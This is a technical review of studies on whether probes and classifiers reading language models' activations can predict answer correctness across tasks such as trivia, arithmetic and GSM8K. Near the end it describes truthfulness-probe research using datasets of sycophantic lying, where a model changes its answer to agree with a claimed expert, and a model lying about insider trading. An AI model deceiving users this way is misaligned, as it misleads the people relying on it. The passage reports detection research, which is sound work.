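| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.879 | 0.612 | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.961 |
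| Mistral 7B | 0.880 | 0.771 | 0.811 | 0.782 | 0.724 | 0.858 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.840 | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.844 | 0.764 | 0.830 |

Ministral 8B shows the problem most clearly. The trivia direction ranks city questions with an AUROC of 0.840, yet with the trivia cutoff the classifier is no better than a coin toss. The ranking cannot be at fault, because a good AUROC guarantees that some cutoff works. If the best possible balanced accuracy is $b$, the share of right answers above any cutoff can exceed the share of wrong answers above it by at most $2b - 1$. The area under the curve is then at most $1 - 2(1-b)^2$, so for a given AUROC $A$

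$$b \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-A}{2}}$$

With $A = 0.84$ this gives at least 0.717. A cutoff chosen on city questions would have reached that with the same trivia direction, so the trivia cutoff must be in the wrong place. Llama 3.3 70B has the same problem on sums, where the bound is 0.713 and the trivia cutoff gives 0.520.

Of the open-model results, this is the closest to the poor calibration found in 2022, when the trivia-only classifier of Kadavath and colleagues ranked arithmetic problems very well but gave them probabilities that were much too low. Here too, the ranking of questions transfers to a new task better than the scores do, though it is unclear whether the scores were too low or too high.

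### How badly the probe did on GSM8K

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe the probe's performance on GSM8K as near random chance. Lugoloobi and colleagues, summarising the same work a few months later, put the AUROC at about 0.6 to 0.7. The six values in the original paper average 0.56 and range from 0.499 to 0.601, with only Qwen 2.5 7B reaching 0.6. They are the same in two versions of the paper.

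Two other sets of figures in the appendix fall mostly or entirely in the higher range, and either might have caused the confusion.

| GSM8K | AUROC, layer chosen on trivia | AUROC, layer chosen on GSM8K | Accuracy after training on GSM8K itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.534 | 0.548 | 0.670 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.499 | 0.625 | 0.671 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.601 | 0.678 | 0.654 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.552 | 0.642 | 0.660 |
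| Mistral 7B | 0.579 | 0.592 | 0.659 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.578 | 0.637 | 0.671 |

The middle column uses the trivia direction at whichever layer works best on GSM8K. Choosing that layer requires GSM8K labels, so this is no longer a pure test of transfer, and taking the best of about 15 to 20 layers also inflates the score somewhat by chance. For Ministral 8B the best layer is layer 2, where the network has barely begun to process the question. The last column gives accuracies, not AUROCs, for a probe trained on GSM8K.

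The lower figures are therefore the right ones for transfer from trivia. "Near chance" is accurate for Llama 3.3 70B but slightly understates the result for Qwen 2.5 7B, whose 0.601 varied by only about 0.015 across parts of the data. The 2022 classifier's 0.624 on GSM8K was higher than all six, but the comparison is rough because the 2022 model wrote out its reasoning.

Lugoloobi and colleagues say that their probes do better on reasoning tasks because they are supervised classifiers, whereas the earlier directions were unsupervised. This seems mistaken, since the difference of averages also requires labels for which answers were right. The bigger difference is that they trained on mathematics problems, not trivia. Their AUROCs, averaged over GSM8K and two harder sets of competition problems, ranged from 0.64 to 0.85. But for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answering at temperature 0,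 a baseline using only the length of the question scored 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the probe. When the same model answered five times and took a majority vote, the probe reached 0.85 and the baseline 0.69. How success is defined can therefore matter as much as which predictor is used.

They also found that the signal weakened as a model reasoned longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent between the low and high reasoning settings, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The activations before a long solution may contain less information about whether its answer will be correct.

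### Are facts and arithmetic really separate?

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude from the GSM8K failure that recalling facts and arithmetic reasoning "may rely on distinct internal verification mechanisms". They also describe the factual correctness direction as structurally misaligned with reasoning tasks.

The obvious objection is the probe's success on sums. If facts and arithmetic had separate signals of correctness, a direction learned from trivia should not predict whether a model can multiply 531 by 955. Yet AUROC on sums was between 0.782 and 0.858 in all six models, higher on average than on trivia. It rises further at other layers. Read at layer 32 instead of 76, the trivia direction in Llama 3.3 70B reaches 0.979 on sums, and in the DeepSeek model a change of layer takes it from 0.848 to 0.963. (These layers were chosen for their results on sums, so the gains are somewhat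 flattering.)

The team could reply that predicting sums is easy. The examples in the prompt are additions, subtractions and multiplications of three-digit numbers, and a model that answers at once will get most of the additions right and many of the multiplications wrong. Suppose the three operations are equally common and the model never fails an addition or a subtraction. If it gets a share $p$ of all the sums right, a predictor that simply gives multiplications a lower score has

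$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3p}$$

For the accuracies in the study, this is between 0.91 and 0.95, which is higher than the probe achieved at its usual layer. The probe's success on arithmetic may therefore show only that training on trivia led it to give multiplication problems lower scores.

That would still need explaining, because the text classifier had the same access to the word "times", yet after training on the same trivia it ranked sums worse than chance. Something in the model's activations, but not in the text embedding, makes a hard multiplication resemble an obscure trivia question. The 0.979 for Llama 3.3 70B is also above the 0.91 that the formula gives for that model, so if the formula's assumptions are roughly right, the direction must also separate some of the multiplications the model can do from those it can't.

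So the results are compatible with a split between questions whose difficulty shows in the model's activations as soon as it has read them and word problems, where it first has to work out what to calculate. They don't support a split between facts and arithmetic. The probe trained on GSM8K had an accuracy of 0.654 to 0.671, not far below the 0.670 to 0.750 that the trivia probe had on trivia, so the activations contain some information about success on word problems. That information could be as simple as the length of the problem, and the team suspects that some directions learned on the smaller sets capture dataset-specific cues, partly because most of them are nearly at right angles to each other.

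The earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues also suggests that timing is part of the explanation. They trained probes on sums and used them to judge the individual steps of GSM8K solutions, taking the model's activations at each equals sign, when the calculation to be done had already been written out. Nobody seems to have tried the trivia direction at the equals sign. If it worked there, the case for separate mechanisms would be very weak.

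### How little training data the probe needs

The team retrained the probe on smaller samples of trivia, ten of each size. It worked well with 160 questions, and with 2,560 it matched the result from the full training set of 48,540. Larger models needed fewer examples. The probe needed the most examples to work on sums, which the team attributes to the variety of arithmetic errors. On GSM8K the AUROC stayed near chance however much trivia the probe was trained on.

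The team takes the small number of samples needed as strong evidence that the model represents its own correctness linearly in activation space, arguing that a more complicated signal would need far more data. This is not a very good argument, because averages converge quickly even when they don't capture the whole signal, and a linear probe will level off early at the best performance it can reach. The GSM8K curve flattens early, at close to useless performance. The team acknowledges in its limitations that non-linear classifiers might predict more.

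If 160 labelled questions are enough to train a probe, an operator who can label 160 questions of the new kind could train one on them directly and set the cutoff at the same time. The accuracies of probes trained on the same kind of question as the test set suggest this would usually be worth doing. Strong models need some care because they get few questions wrong. Llama 3.3 70B gets only 6.6 percent of trivia questions wrong, so 160 questions picked at random would include about eleven failures, and half of the formula for $w$ would depend on those eleven.

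### "I don't know"

The prompts told the models to answer in a fixed format, but some of them replied "I don't know" to some questions. These questions were at the low end of the correctness direction, consistently below questions the model answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction could equally be called a confidence direction, and that a model says it doesn't know only when its confidence is very low.

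The team counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when it computed the direction, so the direction was partly built to give such questions low scores. This doesn't explain why they score lower than ordinary wrong answers, which had the same label. But if the activations before a refusal are very different from the rest, they would pull the average for wrong answers towards themselves and so shape the direction. Leaving the refusals out of training and then scoring them would show whether their low scores depend on including them.

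The most extreme scores on the birth-year questions also seem to reflect confidence. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, while its correct answer for the actor Jim Carter had a very low score. One high-scoring wrong answer gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. Exact-match grading counts that as a failure, though the model clearly had approximate information about when Milne lived. A predictor based only on how famous each person is would produce much the same pattern without using any information about Mistral 7B.

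### What the open-model study leaves out

| | Kadavath and colleagues | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four Anthropic models, up to 52 billion parameters | Six open models, 7 to 70 billion parameters |
| Predictor | Whole network fine-tuned, with a value head | One direction in a frozen network |
| Label for a question | 30 answers at temperature 1 | One answer at temperature 0 |
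| Output | A probability | A score with no fixed scale |
| Facts outside trivia | Not tested | Birth years, cities, Olympic medals |
| Mathematics | Sums; GSM8K with reasoning | Sums; GSM8K without reasoning |
| Code and passages | Python functions, LAMBADA | Not tested |

This study therefore has no counterpart to the 2022 classifier's two largest failures, on LAMBADA and on Python functions. Using a single answer per question also makes the labels cruder. At temperature 0, a question the model would get right 55 percent of the time can have the same label as one it always gets right, and the team names this as a limitation.

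However, the open study tests transfer to tasks closer to trivia than any in the 2022 tests. Questions about birth years or cities require different facts but the same kind of knowledge. Transfer to these tasks was fairly reliable for ranking, though weaker for medals.

### Other attempts with open models

The only self-described replication found is a GitHub repository. According to *rl-llm-calibration-test*, its entry in the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, Aakarsh Nair, Ilinca Vandici, Linus Rösener and others at the University of Tübingen set out to repeat parts of the 2022 paper with open models and datasets. The tags and example commands refer to Llama 2. Ecosyste.ms dates the repository to March 2024 and its last change to April 2024.

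They tested a different part of the paper, using multiple-choice questions to measure whether a model's confidence in its chosen answer matches how often that answer is right. Their datasets include TriviaQA, HumanEval and GSM8K, but they converted all three to multiple choice, so the model picks from a list instead of writing an answer. They mention no P(IK) classifier or transfer test in their summary. They report that calibration improves with model size, and that chat-tuned models become better calibrated and more accurate when the prompt includes several solved examples. On logical and scientific reasoning that was too hard for the models, fine-tuning made them overconfident and less accurate. The overconfidence agrees with the brief 2022 check on chat-style models.

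*Generalized Correctness Models* comes closer in its data. It trains a separate model to predict whether other models, many of them open, will answer correctly. A version trained on TriviaQA alone reached an AUROC of 0.905 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.881 for Google's Gemma 3 27B, with an expected calibration error below 0.03 for both. Adding MMLU, a large set of exam questions, to the training data improved the ranking on trivia but made calibration slightly worse. These results all come from the kinds of question the predictor had trained on. The study also uses prompts that include the model's response, so the figures aren't directly comparable with P(IK) scores.

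Of the other studies already described, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* covers only factual questions, and Li and colleagues train on mathematics. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* does not train on trivia either, and it uses the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning as well as the question. Nobody appears to have fine-tuned a whole open model with a value head on trivia and then tested it on arithmetic, reading passages and Python.

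## A fine-tuned classifier on Qwen-14B, trained on science questions

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) is the open-model study closest to the 2022 training method, though its aim is different. As in 2022, the researchers added a small output layer and fine-tuned the whole network to predict P(IK). They used Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from their employer, Alibaba. But their main training questions came from ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles), and the model only had to judge an answer rather than produce one.

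### Judging a proposed answer

Lang and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no items, each pairing the question with one option. They kept equal numbers of right and wrong options for each question. The model replied 1 if it took the option to be correct and 0 if it didn't. Items it answered correctly went into the classifier's training set with the label "I know", and the rest with "I don't know". Each label seems to be based on one reply, whereas the 2022 team used 30 samples.

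"I know" therefore means "I will judge this proposal correctly". Guessing is right half the time, so complete ignorance of science corresponds to a P(IK) of 0.5, compared with close to 0 on an open trivia question.

Scores well below 0.5 are odder. A low P(IK) on a trivia question is a warning that the model will probably fail, but it doesn't help anyone find the right answer. On a yes-or-no item, a reliable score of 0.13 gives the answer away, because reversing the model's reply would be right 87 percent of the time. Ordinary uncertainty can't produce such a score. Suppose the model thinks an option is right with probability $v$, samples its reply accordingly, and is well calibrated. Its reply is then correct with probability

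$$v^2 + (1-v)^2$$

which is never below 0.5. To go lower, the classifier must have learned something about the model's mistakes, or else its scores are badly calibrated.

Lang and colleagues print six example scores for items from SciQ, another set of science questions. The last column is added here.

| Question, shortened | Proposed answer | P(IK) | Is the proposal right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease when the cell cycle is unregulated | Cancer | 99.6% | Yes |
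| Body system that releases digestive enzymes | Digestive system | 99.6% | Yes |
| What antigens on red blood cells determine | Blood type | 99.6% | Yes |
| What forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain | Acid snow | 13.4% | No (acid rain) |
| Process by which the mantle moves the plates | Continental shift | 13.2% | No (plate tectonics) |
| Little sacs at the end of the bronchioles | Respiratory sacs | 12.7% | No (alveoli) |

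Their caption attributes the low scores to harder problems having lower P(IK). But all three high scores are for right answers, and all three low scores are for wrong answers that sound plausible. A model that accepts any plausible answer would produce this pattern, because it would judge the right answers correctly and the wrong ones incorrectly. Predicting whether that model succeeds would amount to predicting whether the answer is true, which is P(True), a quantity the 2022 team distinguished from P(IK).

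Six printed examples are too few to show whether the classifier does more than detect true statements. Separate AUROCs for right and wrong proposed answers would show this, because a classifier that only detects true statements would do no better than chance within either group. Lang and colleagues report only one AUROC per task.

### Transfer from ARC to five other tasks

The transfer test compared a classifier trained only on ARC with classifiers trained on each test task's own questions. The last column is the ARC classifier's lead over chance (0.5) divided by the own-task classifier's lead.

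| Test task | Subject | AUROC, own-task training | AUROC, ARC training | Lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.9214 | 0.8934 | 93% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 0.8508 | 0.7902 | 83% |
| CosmosQA | What a short everyday story implies | 0.8801 | 0.7992 | 79% |
| Winogrande | Which of two things a sentence refers to | 0.7343 | 0.6355 | 58% |
| GSM8K | School-level word problems | 0.6927 | 0.4773 | None |

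SciQ is barely a transfer test, because ARC also consists of school science. The two reading tasks are a better test. On LAMBADA, the trivia-only classifier kept 30 percent of the four-task classifier's lead, compared with about 80 percent here. The item format may account for much of the difference. Lang and colleagues give nearly every task the same form, a question with a proposed answer to accept or reject, whereas moving from trivia to LAMBADA meant switching from questions to passages with a gap in them. ARC may also teach a more useful skill than trivia does, because the classifier sees an answer next to every question and can learn to judge whether the two fit together.

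These results don't prove that the classifier uses the passage. A model can answer some BoolQ questions from general knowledge, and some wrong answers in CosmosQA may sound wrong even without the story. Running the same items with the passages removed would show how much of the 0.79 depends on the passages.

Lang and colleagues write that even with ARC training alone "we see decent generalization to other tasks". That is fair for SciQ and the two reading tasks, overstated for Winogrande, and wrong for GSM8K. The GSM8K AUROC of 0.4773 is below chance, though probably not by a meaningful amount. If the test set had about 1,300 problems, split evenly between the two labels, random scores would have a standard error of about 0.016, which puts the result less than 1.5 standard errors below 0.5. The ARC classifier's scores were therefore no use for predicting which GSM8K items the model would get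 right. The trivia-only classifier of 2022 reached 0.624 on GSM8K, while the linear probes on frozen models mostly stayed near chance, as the ARC classifier did.

The failure matters more because the team chose Winogrande and GSM8K partly to test transfer from easy questions to hard ones. Qwen-14B did much worse on these two sets than on most of the others. The team concludes that P(IK) generalises to some degree "across tasks and difficulties". The table supports the claim about tasks, but on the two hard sets the classifier lost between two fifths and all of its lead.

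### Why training on GSM8K doesn't help much either

The classifier trained on GSM8K scored only 0.6927 on that task, the lowest own-task score in the table. One reason may be the yes-or-no format, because when a model guesses, chance decides whether it is right, and no classifier can predict that. However, GSM8K problems come without answer options, and Lang and colleagues don't explain whether they converted the problems to this format or, if they did, where the wrong proposed answers came from.

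Suppose the model judges a share $k$ of the items reliably and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is $p = (1+k)/2$. The best possible classifier scores every reliable item above every guessed one, but it can't tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Its AUROC works out to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = \frac{3}{2} - \frac{1}{2p}$$

If a model is right on 90 percent of items, a classifier's AUROC can be at most 0.94. At 62 percent accuracy the limit is about 0.69, the score the GSM8K classifier reached. So if Qwen-14B judged only about 62 percent of GSM8K items correctly, that classifier may already have been as good as it could be. The calculation is idealised, and the limit is higher for a model with a consistent bias, such as accepting every plausible answer, because its mistakes are predictable.

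Proposed answers to GSM8K problems are also hard to judge at a glance. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the 2021 paper that introduced the dataset, includes a problem about a party with 36 sodas and six people. Three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, and the question is how many sodas are left. Until you do the whole calculation, 11 looks as plausible as the correct answer, 14. With science questions, a proposed answer like "acid snow" sounds slightly off before anyone reasons about it.

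The printed solution to that example is also wrong. It counts 3 sodas that nobody drank along with the 5, 9 and 8, and so gives 11 as the answer instead of 14. A model that did the sum correctly would reject 11 and be marked wrong. A classifier can predict such a label only by anticipating errors in the answer key.

If Lang and colleagues left GSM8K as open questions, the limit from guessing no longer applies. The classifier would then have to judge solutions the model hasn't written yet, as in 2022.

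### Choosing whose labels to train on

Lang and colleagues used P(IK) in weak-to-strong generalisation, where a small model labels the training data for a large one. Researchers study this setup as a stand-in for a problem in AI alignment: people may one day have to train models that know more than they do, and their corrections will then sometimes be wrong. Lang and colleagues trained Qwen-14B on its own label for an item when its P(IK) was above 0.8 and on the small model's label otherwise. They also smoothed the small model's labels by mixing each one, at 90 percent weight, with the labels of similar items.

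The table shows the accuracy, in percent, with Qwen-1.8B as the small model. The classifier had trained on ARC.

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 83.80 | 78.92 | 79.13 |
| Qwen-14B, trained on the small model's labels | 88.10 | 80.85 | 81.37 |
| Best rival method on each task | 89.60 | 83.33 | 82.95 |
| P(IK) trained but not used to choose labels | 89.98 | 82.56 | 82.27 |
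| P(IK) used to choose labels, no smoothing | 90.23 | 83.11 | 83.12 |
| Full method | 90.60 | 83.39 | 83.85 |
| Qwen-14B, trained on the true answers | 93.40 | 89.91 | 89.72 |

The full method ranks first every time, but its lead over the next-best method ranges from 0.06 points on BoolQ to 1.00 on SciQ, and the paper gives no error bars. When GPT-2, a much weaker model, provided the labels, the lead was between 1.0 and 2.4 points.

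The middle rows matter most for P(IK). Training the P(IK) layer exposes the network to correct answers from ARC, which could improve it even if the scores went unused. Comparing the fourth and fifth rows removes most of that effect and leaves 0.25 to 0.85 points attributable to the choice of labels. The choice of training set also made little difference. Replacing ARC with Winogrande still gave 89.80 on SciQ and 82.99 on BoolQ, although even a classifier trained for Winogrande ranks its questions only modestly well. So the accuracy gains are weak evidence that P(IK) transferred well.

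All the gains are on science and reading. Lang and colleagues did not try the method on GSM8K, where a classifier trained on ARC would have picked items more or less at random.

Because 0.8 is a fixed cutoff, the method depends on calibration. Ideally, the large model would use its own label whenever it is more likely than the small model to be right. On SciQ, GPT-2 was right 64.7 percent of the time and Qwen-1.8B 83.8 percent, so sensible cutoffs would be roughly 0.65 and 0.84, if the small model is equally reliable on every item. Lang and colleagues used 0.8 for both. They report AUROCs and plots of the score distributions, but no calibration error or Brier score. If scores are too low on a new task, as they often were in 2022, the method relies on the small model more than it should and loses some of its benefit. If they are too high, the large model trains on its own mistakes.

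*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports calibration figures for a related method. A small network estimates which of the small model's labels are right, using that model's frozen activations after it has answered, so the method is closer to P(True) than to P(IK). On chess puzzles, the AUROC was 0.956 with activations taken after the answer and 0.744 with activations taken at the end of the question.

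| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 0.81–0.83 | 0.08–0.11 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | SciQ | 0.851 | 0.072 |
| Chess puzzles | Five multiple-choice sets | 0.556 | 0.034 |

The mathematics row is for three Qwen3 models, and it suggests that predictions about mathematics can transfer when the training is also on mathematics and the predictor sees the finished solution. The chess row has the lowest calibration error and almost no ability to rank, so a good calibration figure from Lang and colleagues would not have been enough by itself. (The MMLU predictor averaged 0.92 across all five multiple-choice sets, but it scored between 0.997 and 1.000 on three of them. For a small model that gets about half of such questions right, scores that close to perfect may mean that some test questions were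 also in the training data.)

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also describe an alternative to a fixed cutoff. It uses a small set of labelled items from the new task. For each possible cutoff $\theta$, they take the error rate $\hat r$ among the $n$ labelled items that score above it and add a margin for sampling error:

$$U(\theta) = \hat r(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n(\theta)}}$$

Here $U$ is an upper bound on the true error rate at a given cutoff, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the true rate is higher than $U$. The chosen cutoff is the lowest one for which $U$ stays within the acceptable error rate. Suppose the acceptable rate is 10 percent, $\delta$ is 0.05, and 4 percent of the selected items are wrong. With 200 selected items, $U$ is 12.7 percent, which is too high, and with 1,000 it is 7.9 percent. In the reported trial with a 10 percent limit, the cutoff was 0.895 and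 kept 16.1 percent of the data.

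## Probes that read the finished answer: one signal of correctness or many

A classifier that sees only the question may fail on a new task because it has to predict whether the model's answer will be correct before the model has written it. Some later studies avoid this limitation by probing the model's activations during or after the answer. These probes estimate something closer to P(True) than to P(IK), but they have more information than any question-only classifier. If they also fail on new tasks, the missing answer can't be the only reason trivia-trained classifiers transfer badly.

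### What the answer adds within a task

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four open models answer questions from ten datasets, with no limit on reply length. They trained linear probes at many positions in the text and found the strongest signal at the exact answer tokens, such as the tokens of "Hartford" in a reply that begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct, with every probe tested on the dataset it was trained on. The last column gives the AUROC for a measure that needs no training, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities.

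| Dataset | Task | Probe at end of question | Probe at exact answer | Lowest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Movies | Who played a given role | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| HotpotQA with context | The same, with Wikipedia documents | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Natural Questions with context | Google queries, with a Wikipedia page | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
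| Winobias | Which profession a pronoun refers to | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Winogrande | Which of two things a pronoun refers to | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Math | Word problems | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Moving the probe from the end of the question to the answer raised the AUROC on every dataset. The gain was largest on the word problems, where the model still had to do a calculation after the question ended. It was 0.20 there, compared with 0.09 on trivia.

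Unlike a P(IK) score, the probe at the answer can also distinguish between different answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and kept the one with the highest probe score. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, which is correct, once. Blaenavon got the highest probe score. Over the whole test, choosing answers this way gave 71 percent accuracy on trivia and 70 percent on word problems, compared with 63 and 55 percent when always taking the most probable next token. The base version of the same model showed no gain on trivia, with 62 percent accuracy using the probe and 63 percent without it.

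### Transfer between ten datasets

The team then trained probes on each dataset and tested them on all the others, giving a grid of ten training sets by ten test sets. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, most scores in the grid were above 0.5, which at first looks like evidence for a common signal of correctness.

Orgad and colleagues' grid is a generous test of transfer, however. They report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so no cell can fall below 0.5 and a probe that ranks a new task backwards counts as a success. An operator without labels for the new task wouldn't know to reverse the scores. The team also chose the layer and token position that worked best on the test dataset, which requires labels too.

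They then compared each cell with what the output alone can achieve. For a probe trained on dataset $A$ and tested on dataset $B$, the quantity of interest is

$$\text{gain}_{A \to B} = \max(\text{AUROC}_{A \to B},\ 1 - \text{AUROC}_{A \to B}) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{lowest logit on } B}$$

The lowest logit, which requires no trained probe, has an AUROC of 0.71 on Math, so a trivia-trained probe that scored 0.70 there would do slightly worse. Probes rarely beat the logit baseline on a dataset they weren't trained on. The exceptions were mostly transfers between factual recall tasks (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies) or between common-sense reasoning tasks (Winobias, Winogrande and MNLI). Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms instead of a universal one. However, probes transferred better from TriviaQA to Math than from Math to TriviaQA, which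 doesn't fit this pattern and which the team leaves unexplained.

With the subtraction, a probe has to beat 0.87 on the IMDB film reviews but only about 0.5 on the three common-sense sets, so an AUROC of 0.65 would be a success on Winogrande and a clear failure on IMDB. Two scores with the same AUROC can also misrank different answers. Combining the transferred probe with the logit and checking whether the ranking improves would show whether the probe adds anything.

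If the part of a probe that transfers is the model's confidence in its own words, that part duplicates the logits, as the team says. But it would still be a signal of correctness that several tasks share, and a classifier that predicts success before the answer has no answer logits to use instead. The comparison with logits is therefore a good reason not to use a transferred probe once the answer exists, but a weaker reason to think that models have no common signal of correctness.

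### Seven tasks and the angles between their probes

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for the cause of such failures in the probes themselves. They used three fairly small open models and seven datasets. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA contain general factual questions, SQuAD has questions about a given passage, BioASQ covers biology, and GSM8K and the easier SVAMP contain math word problems. In the main experiment, the probes read the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B at the token that ends the answer.

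Probes transferred among the three general factual sets, but poorly to or from the biology and mathematics sets. A probe trained on trivia was therefore of little use on word problems, even when it read the finished solution. Differences in the skills tested don't easily explain the poor transfer with BioASQ, the biology set, because biology questions also require factual recall.

The team then compared the weight vectors $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ of probes trained on two different tasks, using the cosine of the angle between them:

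$$\cos(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \frac{\theta_A \cdot \theta_B}{\lVert\theta_A\rVert\,\lVert\theta_B\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Most pairs were below 0.5, which the team calls near-orthogonal, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions were above 0.7. "Orthogonal" is a strong word here, because the activations have 3,584 dimensions and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3584} \approx 0.017$. A cosine of 0.3 would be about eighteen times as large.

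Pairs with a higher cosine transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. Azizian and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the geometry, but this correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation and doesn't establish the direction of causation.

They also trained sparse probes. An ordinary probe gives some weight to nearly every dimension. A sparse probe is trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, $\lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|$, which drives many weights to exactly zero. The dimensions with non-zero weights are the probe's support. Sparse probes performed as well as ordinary ones, and the supports for most pairs of tasks overlapped by less than 15 percent. For TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the overlap was above 30 percent.

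This is suggestive, but small overlaps are weaker evidence than they seem. If two dimensions carry nearly the same information, the penalty favours keeping only one, and which one it keeps can depend on chance details of the training data. Two probes could therefore use entirely different dimensions and still give nearly the same scores.

### A shared direction that both probes miss

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that poor transfer between tasks doesn't show that a model has a separate signal of correctness for each. A probe trained on one task may fail on another even when the model has a direction common to both, because the training data didn't reveal it. They propose that models have directions ranging from domain-specific to fully general, and that a probe trained on a single domain picks up a mixture of them.

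A simplified example with two numbers per activation shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations for right and wrong answers on two tasks cluster around the points in the second column.

| | Activation | Trivia probe (2, 2) | Mathematics probe (−2, 2) | Sum of the probes (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, right | (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Trivia, wrong | (−1, −1) | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Mathematics, right | (−1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
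| Mathematics, wrong | (1, −1) | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Each probe is a difference of averages, like the correctness direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. The trivia probe separates right from wrong trivia answers perfectly, but it gives every mathematics answer a score of 0, so its AUROC there is 0.5. The mathematics probe fails on trivia in the same way, and the cosine between the two probes is 0. Yet on both tasks, the second number of each activation is positive for every right answer and negative for every wrong one.

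The trivia probe misses this because the two numbers rise and fall together on trivia. It can't learn from trivia alone that only the second one matters elsewhere, so it gives them equal weight. Training on both tasks at once lets a probe learn the difference, though here adding the probes is enough.

The sketch proves that a direction can work everywhere even when the probes are orthogonal and transfer is at chance. It doesn't show that the direction is a single signal, because the same four points also fit an account with two unrelated signals, one along each diagonal. Trivia answers separate only along one diagonal, and mathematics answers only along the other. On this reading, (0, 4) works only because it adds the two signals together.

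Testing the summed probe on a task that neither probe was trained on would distinguish the two accounts. The summed probe should work there if the second number tracks correctness in general, but there is no reason to expect it to if that number merely adds two task-specific signals.

### What joint training and erasure found

Ying and colleagues, working mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and on two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements go against the instruction.

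Probes trained on one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four but did barely better than chance on both kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The probe trained on the expectation-inverted set ranked ordinary statements backwards, with an AUROC of about 0.28. A single probe trained on all the sets together did well on each, about matching the best individual probe. As in the sketch, this result leaves open whether a single direction means a single signal.

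They also looked for the different directions separately. After training a probe on all domains, they removed its direction $v$ (scaled to length 1) from every activation,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

and trained a new probe on what was left. Repeating this gave five directions, all at right angles to each other, that were accurate across domains. The first one had an accuracy between 0.85, on logical statements, and 1.00, on a test in which the model lies about insider trading. The team then removed these, along with directions that only some domains had in common, and trained on one domain at a time. The resulting probes were accurate on their own domain and close to chance on the others. So general and specific directions can both be found in the same model, and which kind a probe returns depends on how one trains it.

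Ying and colleagues also argue that the ordinary cosine is the wrong measure. Activations vary a great deal along fewer than 200 directions and hardly at all along thousands of others, and a probe's weights on the others are mostly noise. Their alternative weights each dimension by how much the test data vary along it. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the activations on the test set,

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

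Two probes with weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have an ordinary cosine of 0.1. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, with a variance of 1 in the first and 0.001 in the other two, the weighted cosine is 0.99. The probes then give almost identical scores, although their weights are nearly orthogonal.

The weighted cosine predicted transfer between domains with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation it accounts for) of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, including definitional and empirical statements, even though transfer between those two reached an AUROC of 0.99. A near-zero ordinary cosine is therefore weak evidence that two domains have separate signals.

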